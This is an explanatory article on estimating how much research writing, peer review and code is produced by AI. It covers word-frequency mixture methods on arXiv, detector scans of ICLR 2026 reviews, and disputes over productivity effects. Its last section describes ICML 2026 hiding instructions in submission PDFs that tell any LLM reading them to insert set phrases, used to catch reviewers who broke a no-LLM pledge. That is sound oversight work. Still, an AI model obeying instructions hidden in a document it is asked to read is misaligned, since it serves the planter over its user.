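# Measuring how much new scientific and technical work is produced by AI

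## What it means to say that AI produced a share of the work

AI systems now write, or help people write, some of the world's new research papers, peer reviews, patents, software and mathematical proofs. Academics, publishers and software companies have tried to estimate how large that share is. Their estimates differ widely, and for biomedical papers from a single year they range from 12 to 89 percent. Measurement error explains some of the spread, and much of the rest comes from people counting different things under the same name.

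Most of the systems in question are large language models (LLMs), such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are trained on text and can write prose and code. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes code over many steps with limited supervision. A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post online before peer review, in which other specialists criticise the work and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes to a project, each stored with an author's name and a short message. They usually propose changes to a shared project by opening a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it.

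Work is "AI-assisted" here if a person made it with some help from AI, from light editing to drafting. It is "AI-generated" if AI mainly produced the text, code or result.

### Four choices behind every percentage

Anyone computing the share of work produced by AI has to choose a unit to count, the level of AI involvement at which a unit qualifies, the evidence for deciding whether a unit meets that threshold, and the total to divide by.

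AI's share of the work can be measured in papers, abstracts or sentences. In software it can be measured in projects, pull requests, commits, lines or characters, and inside a company it is often measured in tasks. The choice of unit changes the share, even for the same work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) compared commits on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, and found that the smallest additions, of one to five lines, were 36 percent less common among AI-assisted commits than among human ones, while the largest were almost twice as common. AI's share of lines will therefore tend to be higher than its share of commits.

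The choice of unit can change which tools show up in a count. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compares its own count of commits with another team's count of pull requests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 843 commits in the first count and 814,522 pull requests in the second. Codex delivers its work through pull requests that project owners often "squash" when merging, which combines all the commits into one and removes the agent's name from the record.

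Two estimates of AI use can look alike but measure different things, because they set different thresholds for what counts. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites one estimate that LLMs had "substantially modified" 16.9 percent of the review sentences at EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology, and another that at least 13.5 percent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 involved an LLM. The biomedical figure relies on the method from *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024), which counts an abstract if an LLM processed it at all. A light grammar check by an LLM could therefore be enough to count an abstract in the biomedical figure, but probably not to count a review sentence in the EMNLP figure.

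Some researchers replace the single cut-off with grades. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses four: human-written, low AI involvement, high AI involvement and fully AI-generated. Text counts as fully AI-generated only if a person supplied no more than a topic or direction and the model decided the organisation and wording. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. The human co-authors had to place the work in one of four bands, divided at 95 percent human, half and half, and 95 percent AI.

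Regulators have not settled how to distinguish AI-generated from AI-assisted content either. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, the first draft of a European Union code on labelling AI content separated "fully AI-generated" content, made without any authentic human-authored input, from "AI-assisted" content, which combines human and AI input. The second draft dropped that distinction, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

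The evidence for the numerator matters because measurers rarely watch the work being done and can count only what their tools record. Cognition's *Percentage of Code Written* gives an example. Cognition sells Windsurf, a code editor with AI built in, and tells customers what percentage of their new code came from it. For a time, the company could count only the autocomplete suggestions that programmers accepted, and most customers saw figures of 30 to 50 percent. On 12 June 2025, it also began to count edits by Windsurf's coding agent, which had already been writing code before then. The figures rose "dramatically overnight", and Cognition now tells customers to expect 85 percent or more.

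A dispute about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is the clearest example of how AI's share depends on the denominator. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI was writing 90 percent of the code there, then narrowed this to "many teams" later in the same conversation. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written around October 2025, put the share nearer 50 percent of merged lines, meaning those added to a shared codebase. It estimated that the share would be closer to 90 percent if the total also included every script that was run once and discarded. Both numbers are one outsider's estimates, based on public statements and private conversations with staff, but they differ because they count different code, not because the AI did different work.

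Leaving even a small part of the work out of the total can raise AI's measured share. *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports that AI completed 50 percent of code characters at Google. This figure is the number of AI-suggested characters that programmers accepted, divided by the sum of accepted and hand-typed characters. It leaves out pasted text. If a programmer types 40 characters, accepts 40 from AI and pastes 20, the AI share is 50 percent by Google's formula but 40 percent of all the characters added to the file.

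A fraction can also mislead when its numerator and denominator are measured at different times. Span's *What is the definition of Accepted AI lines*, a help page from a firm that sells software metrics, tells customers not to worry if AI's share of their code exceeds 100 percent. Span counts AI lines when a programmer accepts them in the editor and total lines when a pull request merges, so a suggestion that is accepted but deleted before the merge counts toward the AI lines and not the total.

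### How many items, and how much of each

Prevalence is the share of items with AI involvement above a stated level. Intensity is the share of an item that AI produced, measured for example in sentences or lines. If every author in a field uses an LLM only to fix grammar, prevalence is 100 percent but intensity is very low. A field where one author in ten generates whole papers and the rest use no AI arguably has a bigger problem, even though its prevalence is only 10 percent.

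Intensity is easy to compute for anyone who has both the human draft and the edited version. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use an "edit ratio", which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer of the two. If an LLM replaces 40 words in a 200-word abstract, the ratio is 40/200, or 0.2. They set untouched human text at 0 and fully generated text at 1. Almost all researchers who study published papers lack the human draft, so they must infer intensity from the finished text.

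*MixDetect* (2026) attempts that inference and further divides the quantity into how much of a text AI edited and how heavily it edited each part. In its tests, asking for heavier editing mostly spread changes over more of the text without making each change much heavier. The same intensity figure can therefore describe a page of small corrections or a single rewritten paragraph.

### What a share of the text leaves out

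The wording and ideas in a text can come from different sources. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, points out that a passage edited by AI may still be human-authored, and that AI may shape a passage's concepts without writing any of its sentences. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reviews earlier schemes for describing AI's part in writing and finds that many grade it by originality, effort and initiative, which a word count doesn't measure.

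The Agents4Science organisers asked separately about human and AI involvement in the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis and the writing. Bianchi and colleagues found that, even at a conference built around AI authors, people reported more human involvement in the first two stages than in the last two. Measuring only the prose of those papers would therefore have overstated AI's part in the hypotheses and experimental design.

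A share is also a poor measure of displacement, meaning how much human work the AI work replaced. The members of a laboratory might write 100 scripts a year, then acquire a coding agent that writes another 100 a year that nobody would have bothered to write, mostly charts and small conveniences. AI's share of the scripts would rise from zero to half, even though the people write as many as before.

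Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including exploratory work, documentation and "nice-to-have" tools. The exact figure deserves little weight because it is self-reported by an AI company's staff, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. But it does show why AI's share of the work cannot measure how much faster people work, since some of that work is additional. A Redwood Research post similarly argues that AI produces low-value code so easily that it can push the percentage up while adding little to useful output. The post's rough guess is that engineers with 90 percent AI-written code would be less than twice as productive.

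### One paper, five answers

An invented example shows how much these choices affect the measured AI share. A biologist has an idea for a study, collects the data herself and writes a paper of 250 sentences. A coding agent writes 950 of the 1,000 lines of code that analyse the data. She then asks an LLM to polish the ten-sentence abstract, and it corrects the grammar and changes a word or two in each sentence.

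| What the measurer counts | How the paper comes out |
|---|---|
| Abstracts that an LLM processed in any way | Counts in full |
| Sentences of the paper that an LLM changed | 10 of 250, or 4 percent |
| Papers whose authors declare AI use | Probably does not count |
| Lines of code that AI wrote | 950 of 1,000, or 95 percent |
| Papers whose central idea came from AI | Does not count |

The third row depends on her journal's disclosure rules. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from a trade body for academic publishers, sorts AI use into nine classes and lets each publisher decide which ones authors must declare. Language polishing is a separate class, and the association's 2023 guidelines recommend that authors need not disclose it. The classification covers only manuscript preparation, so it does not include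 having AI write new research code. A biologist whose journal followed these documents exactly could therefore declare nothing without breaking a rule.

Her answer of 4 percent in the second row is also fragile, because it would fall to zero if the threshold were "substantially modified". A journal of a hundred papers like hers would have a prevalence of 100 percent by the first row and an intensity of 4 percent by the second. All of these figures would be correct. Someone worried about whether a human understands the analysis would learn most from the fourth row, which cannot be filled in by studying the paper's prose.

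### Four kinds of evidence

Text and style analysis examines the finished work. A detector labels individual items as human or AI-made, while a population-level estimate gives only the AI share of a whole collection. Researchers can apply both to millions of old papers without needing anything from the people who wrote them. Both methods measure how closely text resembles AI output, which is not proof that AI was used. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) measures the share of each paper's text that looks like LLM output. This share is above zero even for papers from before 2023, partly because academic prose was already standardised, so the analysis relies on the change after 2022 rather than the absolute level. AI editing is harder to detect than AI generation. Shan and colleagues show that generated text tends to have a more varied vocabulary and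 a more even spread of words than human text, whereas AI-edited text lacks that joint pattern. Text analysis also can't show whether AI contributed to the ideas, data or code behind a paper.

Disclosure means asking people how they used AI, through a statement in the paper, a submission form or a survey. Only the authors know where an idea came from or why they used a tool, so disclosure is the only source that can reveal AI's role beyond the wording. But people may forget, misjudge or conceal what they did, and they answer only the question they are asked. Xexéo considers a sentence such as "AI was used in the preparation of this manuscript" often true but weak, since it could describe both a spelling check and a ghost-written argument.

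Coding tools often leave marks in a project's history. Khosravani and Mockus sort them into four types: a separate account under which the agent commits, a fixed phrase or co-author line in the commit message, a tag that the tool adds to the programmer's own name, and a settings file for the tool somewhere in the project. Anyone can look for these marks in public code, and they usually identify the tool. But some tools leave no mark and commit under the programmer's name, and squashing commits together destroys existing marks. A settings file shows only that somebody prepared the project for an agent, not that the agent wrote anything. A co-author line may appear on a commit that a person wrote almost entirely.

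Telemetry, the usage data that a tool or company records automatically, comes closest to direct observation of the work. An editor can log each keystroke and accepted suggestion, so it can separate a person's contributions to a file from the machine's in far more detail than an outsider could. But the log covers only what happens inside the tool. Cognition measures code when it is committed and cannot follow it into later sessions, so it misses any later rewriting. It attributes large pastes to neither person nor AI, which would include code that a programmer copied from a chatbot in another window, and it counts documentation as code. Outsiders can seldom inspect the records, and the company that publishes the percentage often sells the tool.

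## Papers on arXiv: estimating the AI share from word frequencies in a whole collection

arXiv is a public website where researchers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post preprints. It holds three decades of dated papers, so anyone can compare how people in a field wrote before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, worked out a way to turn that kind of comparison into a percentage. They tried it first on conference peer reviews, which is where the figure of 16.9 percent for EMNLP 2023 comes from. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, then applied it to papers.

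### The mixture method

The method gives a population-level estimate. It treats the sentences in a collection as a mixture of human ones and AI ones, and looks for the AI share, written α, that best explains how often each word occurs. For any single word:

observed rate = (1 − α) × human rate + α × AI rate

Suppose that "pivotal" occurs in 1 percent of human sentences, 11 percent of AI sentences and 3 percent of the sentences in a new batch of papers (the numbers are invented). If α is the share of sentences in the batch that AI wrote, then 3 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 11. This gives 10α = 2, so α is 20 percent.

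If the batch has 10,000 sentences, 8,000 are human, and 80 of those contain "pivotal". Of the 2,000 AI sentences, 220 contain it. More than a quarter of the sentences with the word are therefore human, and 1,780 AI sentences don't have it. The word doesn't reliably show who wrote any one sentence, but its frequency still gives the right AI share for the batch.

With a single word, chance could easily have made the count 270 or 330 instead of 300, which would put α at 17 or 23 percent. Liang and colleagues therefore use the whole vocabulary at once. For each sentence, they compute P, the probability that a human sentence would contain exactly that set of words, and Q, the same probability for an AI sentence. To get P, they multiply together the human rate of every vocabulary word that is in the sentence and one minus the human rate of every vocabulary word that isn't. They compute Q in the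 same way from the AI rates.

The probability of the sentence under the mixture is then (1 − α)P + αQ. The estimate of α is the value that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of this probability over all sentences. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the AI share that makes the observed text most probable. With only one word in the vocabulary, it gives the same 20 percent as the calculation above. Multiplying the rates assumes that words occur independently of each other, which is false for real prose, so the method should be trusted only if it gives the right answer on text whose AI share is known.

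The human rates come from papers posted in 2020. The AI rates are harder, because nobody has a pile of papers that are known to be AI-written and otherwise similar to the human ones. Asking an LLM to write a paper from its title would produce invented results. Liang and colleagues instead had an LLM condense a human paragraph into an outline, and then had it write a full paragraph from the outline. The two paragraphs cover almost the same content, so differences in their vocabulary mostly reflect style. The team built separate distributions for each field, and for abstracts and introductions within each field. (The excess-vocabulary method, common in work on biomedical papers, skips the AI text and measures how far words have risen above their old trend.)

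### The estimates up to 2024

Liang and colleagues analyzed 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. Most came from arXiv, and the rest from the biology preprint site bioRxiv and 15 Nature portfolio journals. To test the method, they mixed LLM text into human text from 2022, before ChatGPT, in known proportions from 0 to 25 percent. The estimates were always within 3.5 percentage points of the true proportion.

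| Field | November 2022 | Abstracts, September 2024 | Introductions, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 2.4% | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 2.9% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Nature portfolio | 3.4% | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Mathematics | 2.5% | 7.7% | 4.1% |

The November 2022 column is effectively a false positive rate, since ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Subtracting it leaves a rise of about 20 percentage points for computer science abstracts and about 5 for mathematics. Liang and colleagues also report that the method overestimates low shares and underestimates high ones, so the gap between fields may be wider than the table shows.

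These are shares of sentences, not of papers. An α of 22.5 percent could mean that that share of authors used an LLM for their whole abstract, or that every author used one for two or three sentences in ten. Light edits barely raise the estimates. When the team had an LLM proofread 1,000 abstracts from each field, the estimates rose by only about one percentage point.

The AI share was higher among first authors who post often. In computer science abstracts, it was 22.9 percent for those with three or more preprints in a year and 20.0 percent for the rest. The share was also higher in short papers and in papers that closely resembled another paper. These are correlations between groups of papers, and most of the differences are only two to four percentage points.

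### Where the method can go wrong

The validation test shows only that the method works when the AI text in the collection resembles the AI text used to build the reference distribution. The two are more likely to differ as companies release new models. If newer models use the words the reference model overuses less often, some new AI text will resemble human writing. *Beyond Via* (2026) therefore uses several LLMs to rewrite 2,000 arXiv abstracts for its comparison of word frequencies.

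Word-frequency estimates of the AI share can differ by a factor of two, even for the same field and period. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists two for arXiv computer science papers up to January 2024, one reaching 17.5 percent and the other 35 percent.

Authors can also remove the telltale words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" and several similar words became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people began pointing them out in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracts less suspicion, kept becoming more common. In the invented example, suppose authors edit their AI sentences until only 6 percent contain "pivotal". If the true share is 20 percent, the word would appear in 2 percent of all sentences, and someone still using the old AI rate of 11 percent would estimate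 α at 10 percent.

It is hard to tell how much of the decline is deliberate. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) found that far more style words rose and then fell in frequency in arXiv computer science abstracts in the LLM era than before it, but notes that the same pattern could appear if newer models use those words less.

Researchers now read a lot of LLM prose and may be picking up some of its vocabulary, which would bias the estimate in the other direction, upward. If the human rate of "pivotal" doubled to 2 percent for this reason, the method would give an AI share of 10 percent for a collection that contained no AI text. Nobody can measure this effect directly, because there is no longer a large body of new papers by authors who are known to have avoided both LLMs and everything written with them.

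A related problem is that the method can mistake some genres of human writing for AI writing. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran the 2024 version of the method on computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. The estimated AI share was 1.9 percent for ordinary research papers but 13.1 percent for reviews, surveys and position papers. They corrected their later estimates for this bias, assuming it stays constant.

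Finally, abstracts and introductions can contain more or less AI text than the rest of a paper. Liang and colleagues found less of it in the methods and experiments sections of computer science papers. Elazar and Antoniak found that Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged the full text of only 58 percent of 430 papers whose abstracts it had flagged as AI-generated. But unslop (2026), which makes its own detector, has seen a paper score under 20 percent on its abstract and over 70 percent on its body.

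### Newer estimates

The 22 percent figure for computer science is now more than two years old. Elazar and Antoniak reran the method and extended the series to 2025, when it estimated the AI share of computer science abstracts at 18.9 percent for ordinary papers and 28.2 percent for reviews. Pangram flagged 23.3 percent of the same ordinary papers and 43.3 percent of the same reviews. For ordinary papers, Pangram's figure had grown almost ninefold since 2023, while the word-frequency figure had grown only threefold. An ageing reference distribution would produce that pattern, though the two tools also differ in other ways.

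The most careful recent attempt to deal with the weak points is Saad and Ting (2026), *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, which analysed the main text of 207,111 arXiv papers, all in astronomy. Saad and Ting also use a mixture, but count 38 marker words in each paper relative to its length. Their AI reference is 392 papers whose authors said they had used an LLM, so it reflects what astronomers publish after editing, and the reference can change over time. They estimate that 20 percent of papers carried a trace of LLM use in 2024, 54 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in the first half of 2026.

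These numbers are higher than Liang's partly because the threshold for counting a paper is lower. Nearly all of the 392 authors said they had used the LLM for grammar, clarity or language editing, and a paper counts even if that was the only use. The estimates also depend heavily on the human baseline. Saad and Ting get 54 percent by assuming that, without LLMs, marker words would have kept becoming more common at their pre-2020 pace. If they assume instead that human use of these words stayed at its 2020 level, they get 80 percent. Their lowest estimate for 2025 under any variant is 36 percent.

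The 2026 estimate is less certain because LLM-assisted papers used the marker words at only 1.5 times the human rate by then, down from 3.5 times in 2023. In simulations with a gap that small, the method still came within about six percentage points of most true shares. But Saad and Ting gave it the correct human baseline in those simulations, and nobody has that baseline for real papers.

Detectors that judge papers one at a time mostly give lower figures, since they look for text that AI largely wrote. unslop scored the full text of 12,750 papers from ten groups of fields and flagged about a third of new ones in the period to July 2026. Its threshold flags 0.4 percent of papers from before ChatGPT, and it sampled only about 25 papers per field per month. *The rising tide pt1* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Pangram flagged about a quarter of quantum physics abstracts from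 April 2026 as entirely AI-generated, and that another detector, GPTZero, flagged 1.5 times as many.

Mathematics no longer lags as clearly as it did in 2024. The detector in *SnapJudge* (2026), built for mathematical text, flagged 17.6 percent of sampled arXiv proofs from August 2026 and almost none from before ChatGPT. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August.

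Based on these estimates, AI probably wrote much of the text in about a third of new arXiv papers by mid-2026 and helped with the writing of many more. But short-term changes in such estimates may be misleading. In *MELD* (2026), the share of arXiv's artificial intelligence category that another detector flagged fell from 47 percent in January 2026 to 30 percent in June. It seems unlikely that AI researchers stopped using LLMs that quickly, and more likely that the detector was missing newer AI-written text.

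### Whether authors who use LLMs write more papers

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, December 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues used a related measure for a different purpose, to study whether researchers post more papers once they start using LLMs. The study covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for social science, law and the humanities.

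They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They then estimated α for each abstract and counted an author as an LLM user from the first month in which one of the author's abstracts crossed a threshold. This is a much more demanding use of the method than Liang's, because each point in Liang's validation test used 30,000 sentences, whereas an abstract might have ten.

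The LLM users' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, compared with similar authors whose abstracts never crossed the threshold. The arXiv analysis leaves out core AI subfields, which were growing quickly anyway. The rise was larger for people who probably speak English as a second language. Among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it ranged from 43.0 percent on arXiv to 89.3 percent on bioRxiv. Among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 23.7 percent on arXiv and 46.2 percent on SSRN.

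Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether good writing still indicates good research. They scored the complexity of each text from its sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints posted since 2023 had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Publication within 18 months is a crude test of quality, but the same reversal appeared in the scores that reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. An editor who relies on polished prose to spot careful work would therefore be misled by LLM-assisted papers.

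### Testing the causal claim

Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not identify a causal effect. Researchers choose when to start using an LLM, and someone with three projects to write up has more papers coming and more reason to want help. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a further problem that would arise even if the detector flagged papers at random.

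Suppose each paper has a 15 percent chance of being flagged. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 15 percent chance of a flag that month, and one who posts five has a 56 percent chance (1 − 0.85⁵). The first flagged month therefore tends to be a busy one, and the month before it, which by definition contains no flagged paper, tends to be a quiet one. The study used that earlier month as its baseline, so a return to normal output after the first flag looks like an increase. If an author's monthly output varies at random around a fixed average (a Poisson distribution), it appears to rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a paper is flagged. At 15 percent, output appears to rise by 18 percent with no change in the author's behaviour.

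Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 such authors 1,000 times. When they dated each author by the first flag, the standard statistical test wrongly found a rise 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent when they assigned dates at random. They then rebuilt the study with real arXiv data and found an average rise of about 43 percent. The rise was about 45 percent when they replaced the detector with a check for the words "data", "paper" or "find", and about 35 percent when they used random flags. When they ran the LLM detector on data from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed, the rise was about 12 percent.

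Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the artefact is real but too small to explain their result. They assigned flags at random, at the same rate as their detector, and found that output was still about 13 percent higher after a real flag than after a random one, or 20 percent higher with a stricter threshold.

They also tried designs that avoid the quiet baseline month. In one, they used 2023 papers to identify LLM users, then compared those users' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17 to 25 percent, while the same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data showed no rise. This design has no control group, so the estimate would include the effect of anything else that raised output over those two years. In another, they included future LLM users in the control group, which should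 bias the estimate downwards, and found a rise of about 7 percent.

The association therefore still seems to hold, but on arXiv it is perhaps 7 to 25 percent instead of 36. None of the new designs accounts for the possibility that researchers start using an LLM because they already have more to write up, and the reply again makes no causal claim.

Submission counts can be used as a check without a detector. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who had an AI agent do the analysis and write the first draft, found that the number of new arXiv papers outside computer science grew by 8.1 percent a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to the archive's long-run rate. This growth rate rules out a large general jump in output during the years the *Science* study covers, but not a modest one. If a fifth of authors had each written 36 percent more papers, the total would have risen by only about 7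 percent, which would be hard to see when spread over two years.

From December 2025 to September 2026, submissions outside computer science ran 17 percent above trend, soon after companies released models that could carry out long research tasks with little supervision. Mathematics papers more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 in September 2026. Contaldi's counts can't be used to identify which papers AI helped to write. The evidence that AI caused the rise is its timing and the fact that it was largest in fields where people can do all the work at a desk. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. This may do little to slow the growth in mathematics, because about two-thirds of that growth came from more people posting papers and less than a fifth from more papers per person.

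## Peer reviews at ICLR 2026: running a detector on every review

Liang and colleagues applied their word-frequency method to peer reviews, counting only adjectives. They generated AI reviews for comparison by giving an LLM real papers and the conferences' reviewer instructions. In the ICLR 2024 reviews, "commendable" was almost ten times as common as before, and "meticulous" about 35 times. They estimated that LLMs had substantially modified 10.6 percent of the review sentences at ICLR 2024, a smaller share than at EMNLP 2023. LLM use rose sharply in the last three days before a deadline and was higher among reviewers who never replied to the authors' responses.

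Counting whole reviews gives a different figure from counting sentences. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, cite a study that found AI assistance in at least 15.8 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2024. Liang and colleagues saw no significant sign of LLM use in reviews for Nature portfolio journals, but that has probably changed. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used a separately trained detector on reviews from ICLR and Nature Communications, and reports that AI text became more common up to 2025.

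### The scan

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, makes its reviews public while it is still deciding which papers to accept. When the reviews for ICLR 2026 appeared in November 2025, authors began sharing ones that looked machine-written. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* collects some of them. One reviewer complained of "too much empty space", probably because an LLM had failed to read the figures. Another had pasted in an LLM's answer, including its opening remarks to the user.

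Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, received unusually wordy reviews that asked for non-standard statistical analyses. He offered a reward on X to anyone who would scan the conference for AI text. The head of Pangram Labs replied the next day, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), which summarises a report in Nature. Pangram sells AI detectors, so it had a commercial interest in the result, and it ends its write-up by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection.

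Pangram screened about 75,800 reviews and 19,490 submissions. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, were fully AI-generated and that more than half had some AI involvement. The submissions contained less AI text. Pangram rated 61 percent of them as mostly human-written, 9 percent as more than half AI-generated, and several hundred as fully AI-generated. The conference had removed some AI-generated papers before the scan. Pangram used different models for reviews and submissions, so the two sets of figures are only loosely comparable.

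### How the detector works

Pangram's detector is a neural network trained to tell human text from AI text using many labelled examples of both. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the training. The human examples come from a pool of about 28 million documents from 2021 or earlier. For each one used in training, an LLM writes a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. If the human text is a four-star review of a restaurant, the LLM writes a four-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the network might learn to rely on differences in length or topic and miss the differences in style.

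Most texts are easy to classify, so adding more random examples soon stops helping. Emi and Spero therefore run the partly trained network over the pool, collect human documents that it wrongly labels as AI, add them and their mirrors to the training set, and train the network again. This cut the false positive rate on documents kept out of training from 2.29 percent to 0.02 percent.

For the ICLR submissions, Pangram split each paper into segments and computed the percentage that the classifier labelled as AI. For the reviews, it used a second model, EditLens, which estimates how much AI has edited a text. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) had LLMs edit human texts using 303 instructions, some asking only for corrections and others for substantial rewriting. They measured how much each edited text differed from the original, then trained a network to predict that difference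 from the edited text alone. Pangram sorts the results into five bands, from fully human-written to fully AI-generated.

A review in the top band reads like text that an LLM wrote from scratch, but the reviewer may still have read the paper carefully and supplied the criticisms.

### Checking the 21 percent

Pangram also ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews as a negative control, a test where the right answer is known to be zero, because people wrote those reviews before ChatGPT existed. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* reports that, of more than 10,000 reviews, EditLens labelled none as fully AI-generated and 12 as AI-edited to any degree. Emi gives the error rates as about 1 in 1,000 for the "lightly edited" label, 1 in 5,000 for "medium" and 1 in 10,000 for "heavy".

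A detector that makes no errors in 10,000 tries very probably has a true error rate below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, it would wrongly label at most about 23 of the 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. Such errors can't explain the 15,899 reviews it labeled that way, unless reviewers' own style has changed a lot since 2022.

But the control contains no reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished, so it can't show how often EditLens mistakes polishing for generation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that recent commercial detectors had become much better at catching fully AI-generated reviews, while polished ones remained a problem. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which introduces a rival detector for peer reviews, compared it with EditLens on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026:

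| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 44% | 34% |
| Human, refined by an LLM | 32% | 61% |
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |

The detectors differ by ten percentage points on how many reviews involved AI, but almost fivefold on how many were written outright by AI. Nobody knows the true labels, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that MELD, the detector whose arXiv figures fell oddly in 2026, flagged roughly 45 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews. MELD also flagged 39.5 percent of human reviews that an LLM had only polished, so its count includes both AI-written and AI-polished reviews.

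Detectors also miss AI text, which would make the 21 percent figure too low. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports that a small version of EditLens caught 94.5 percent of the LLM-written reviews in one collection but only 65.2 percent in another. The finding that about half or more of the reviews involved AI therefore seems fairly solid, but the 21 percent figure depends heavily on how one company's model separates editing from generation.

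### What ICLR allowed and how it responded

Most of the AI use Pangram found may have been within the rules. ICLR let reviewers use LLMs to improve their writing if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for whatever they posted. According to Emi's summary, having an LLM write the whole review could breach ICLR's code of ethics, because the reviewer would be passing off the LLM's opinion as their own and might be breaking confidentiality.

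ICLR (2025) announced its response on 19 November 2025, the day after Pangram published its results. It would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine more closely, and would rely on its area chairs, who each oversee the reviews for a group of papers, to find the problems. ICLR warned that reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own submissions rejected.

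ICLR said in a later retrospective that it ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs about a review only if both flagged it as entirely LLM-generated. The area chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of low quality, much like a very short review. Reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in future years.

The retrospective doesn't give how many reviews both detectors flagged or how many reviewers were penalized, so it can't be used to check Pangram's figure of 21 percent. It gives more detail about enforcement against papers. ICLR found that many submissions cited documents that didn't exist, and at least three people looked at each suspect paper before it was rejected. These rejections are among the 779 that ICLR made for breaking its rules on procedure or content.

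### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a test that does not depend on writing style. It placed each reviewer for its 2026 conference under one of two policies. One banned LLMs, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge the work. ICML did not assign the ban to anyone who had insisted on the permissive policy.

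The organisers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission. Human readers couldn't see it, but it told any LLM that processed the file to include two phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every match, in case the reviewer was only pointing out the hidden text. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of those reviewers.

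The method comes from Rao and colleagues, and its main advantage is a mathematical limit on false accusations. Suppose the organisers randomly draw one phrase per paper from a list of 100,000, and a human-written review contains three phrases from the list. The chance that the paper's phrase is among them is 3 in 100,000, however the reviewer writes. A classifier lacks this protection because its false positive rate is an average over many people's past writing, so it could flag every review by someone whose natural style resembles an LLM's.

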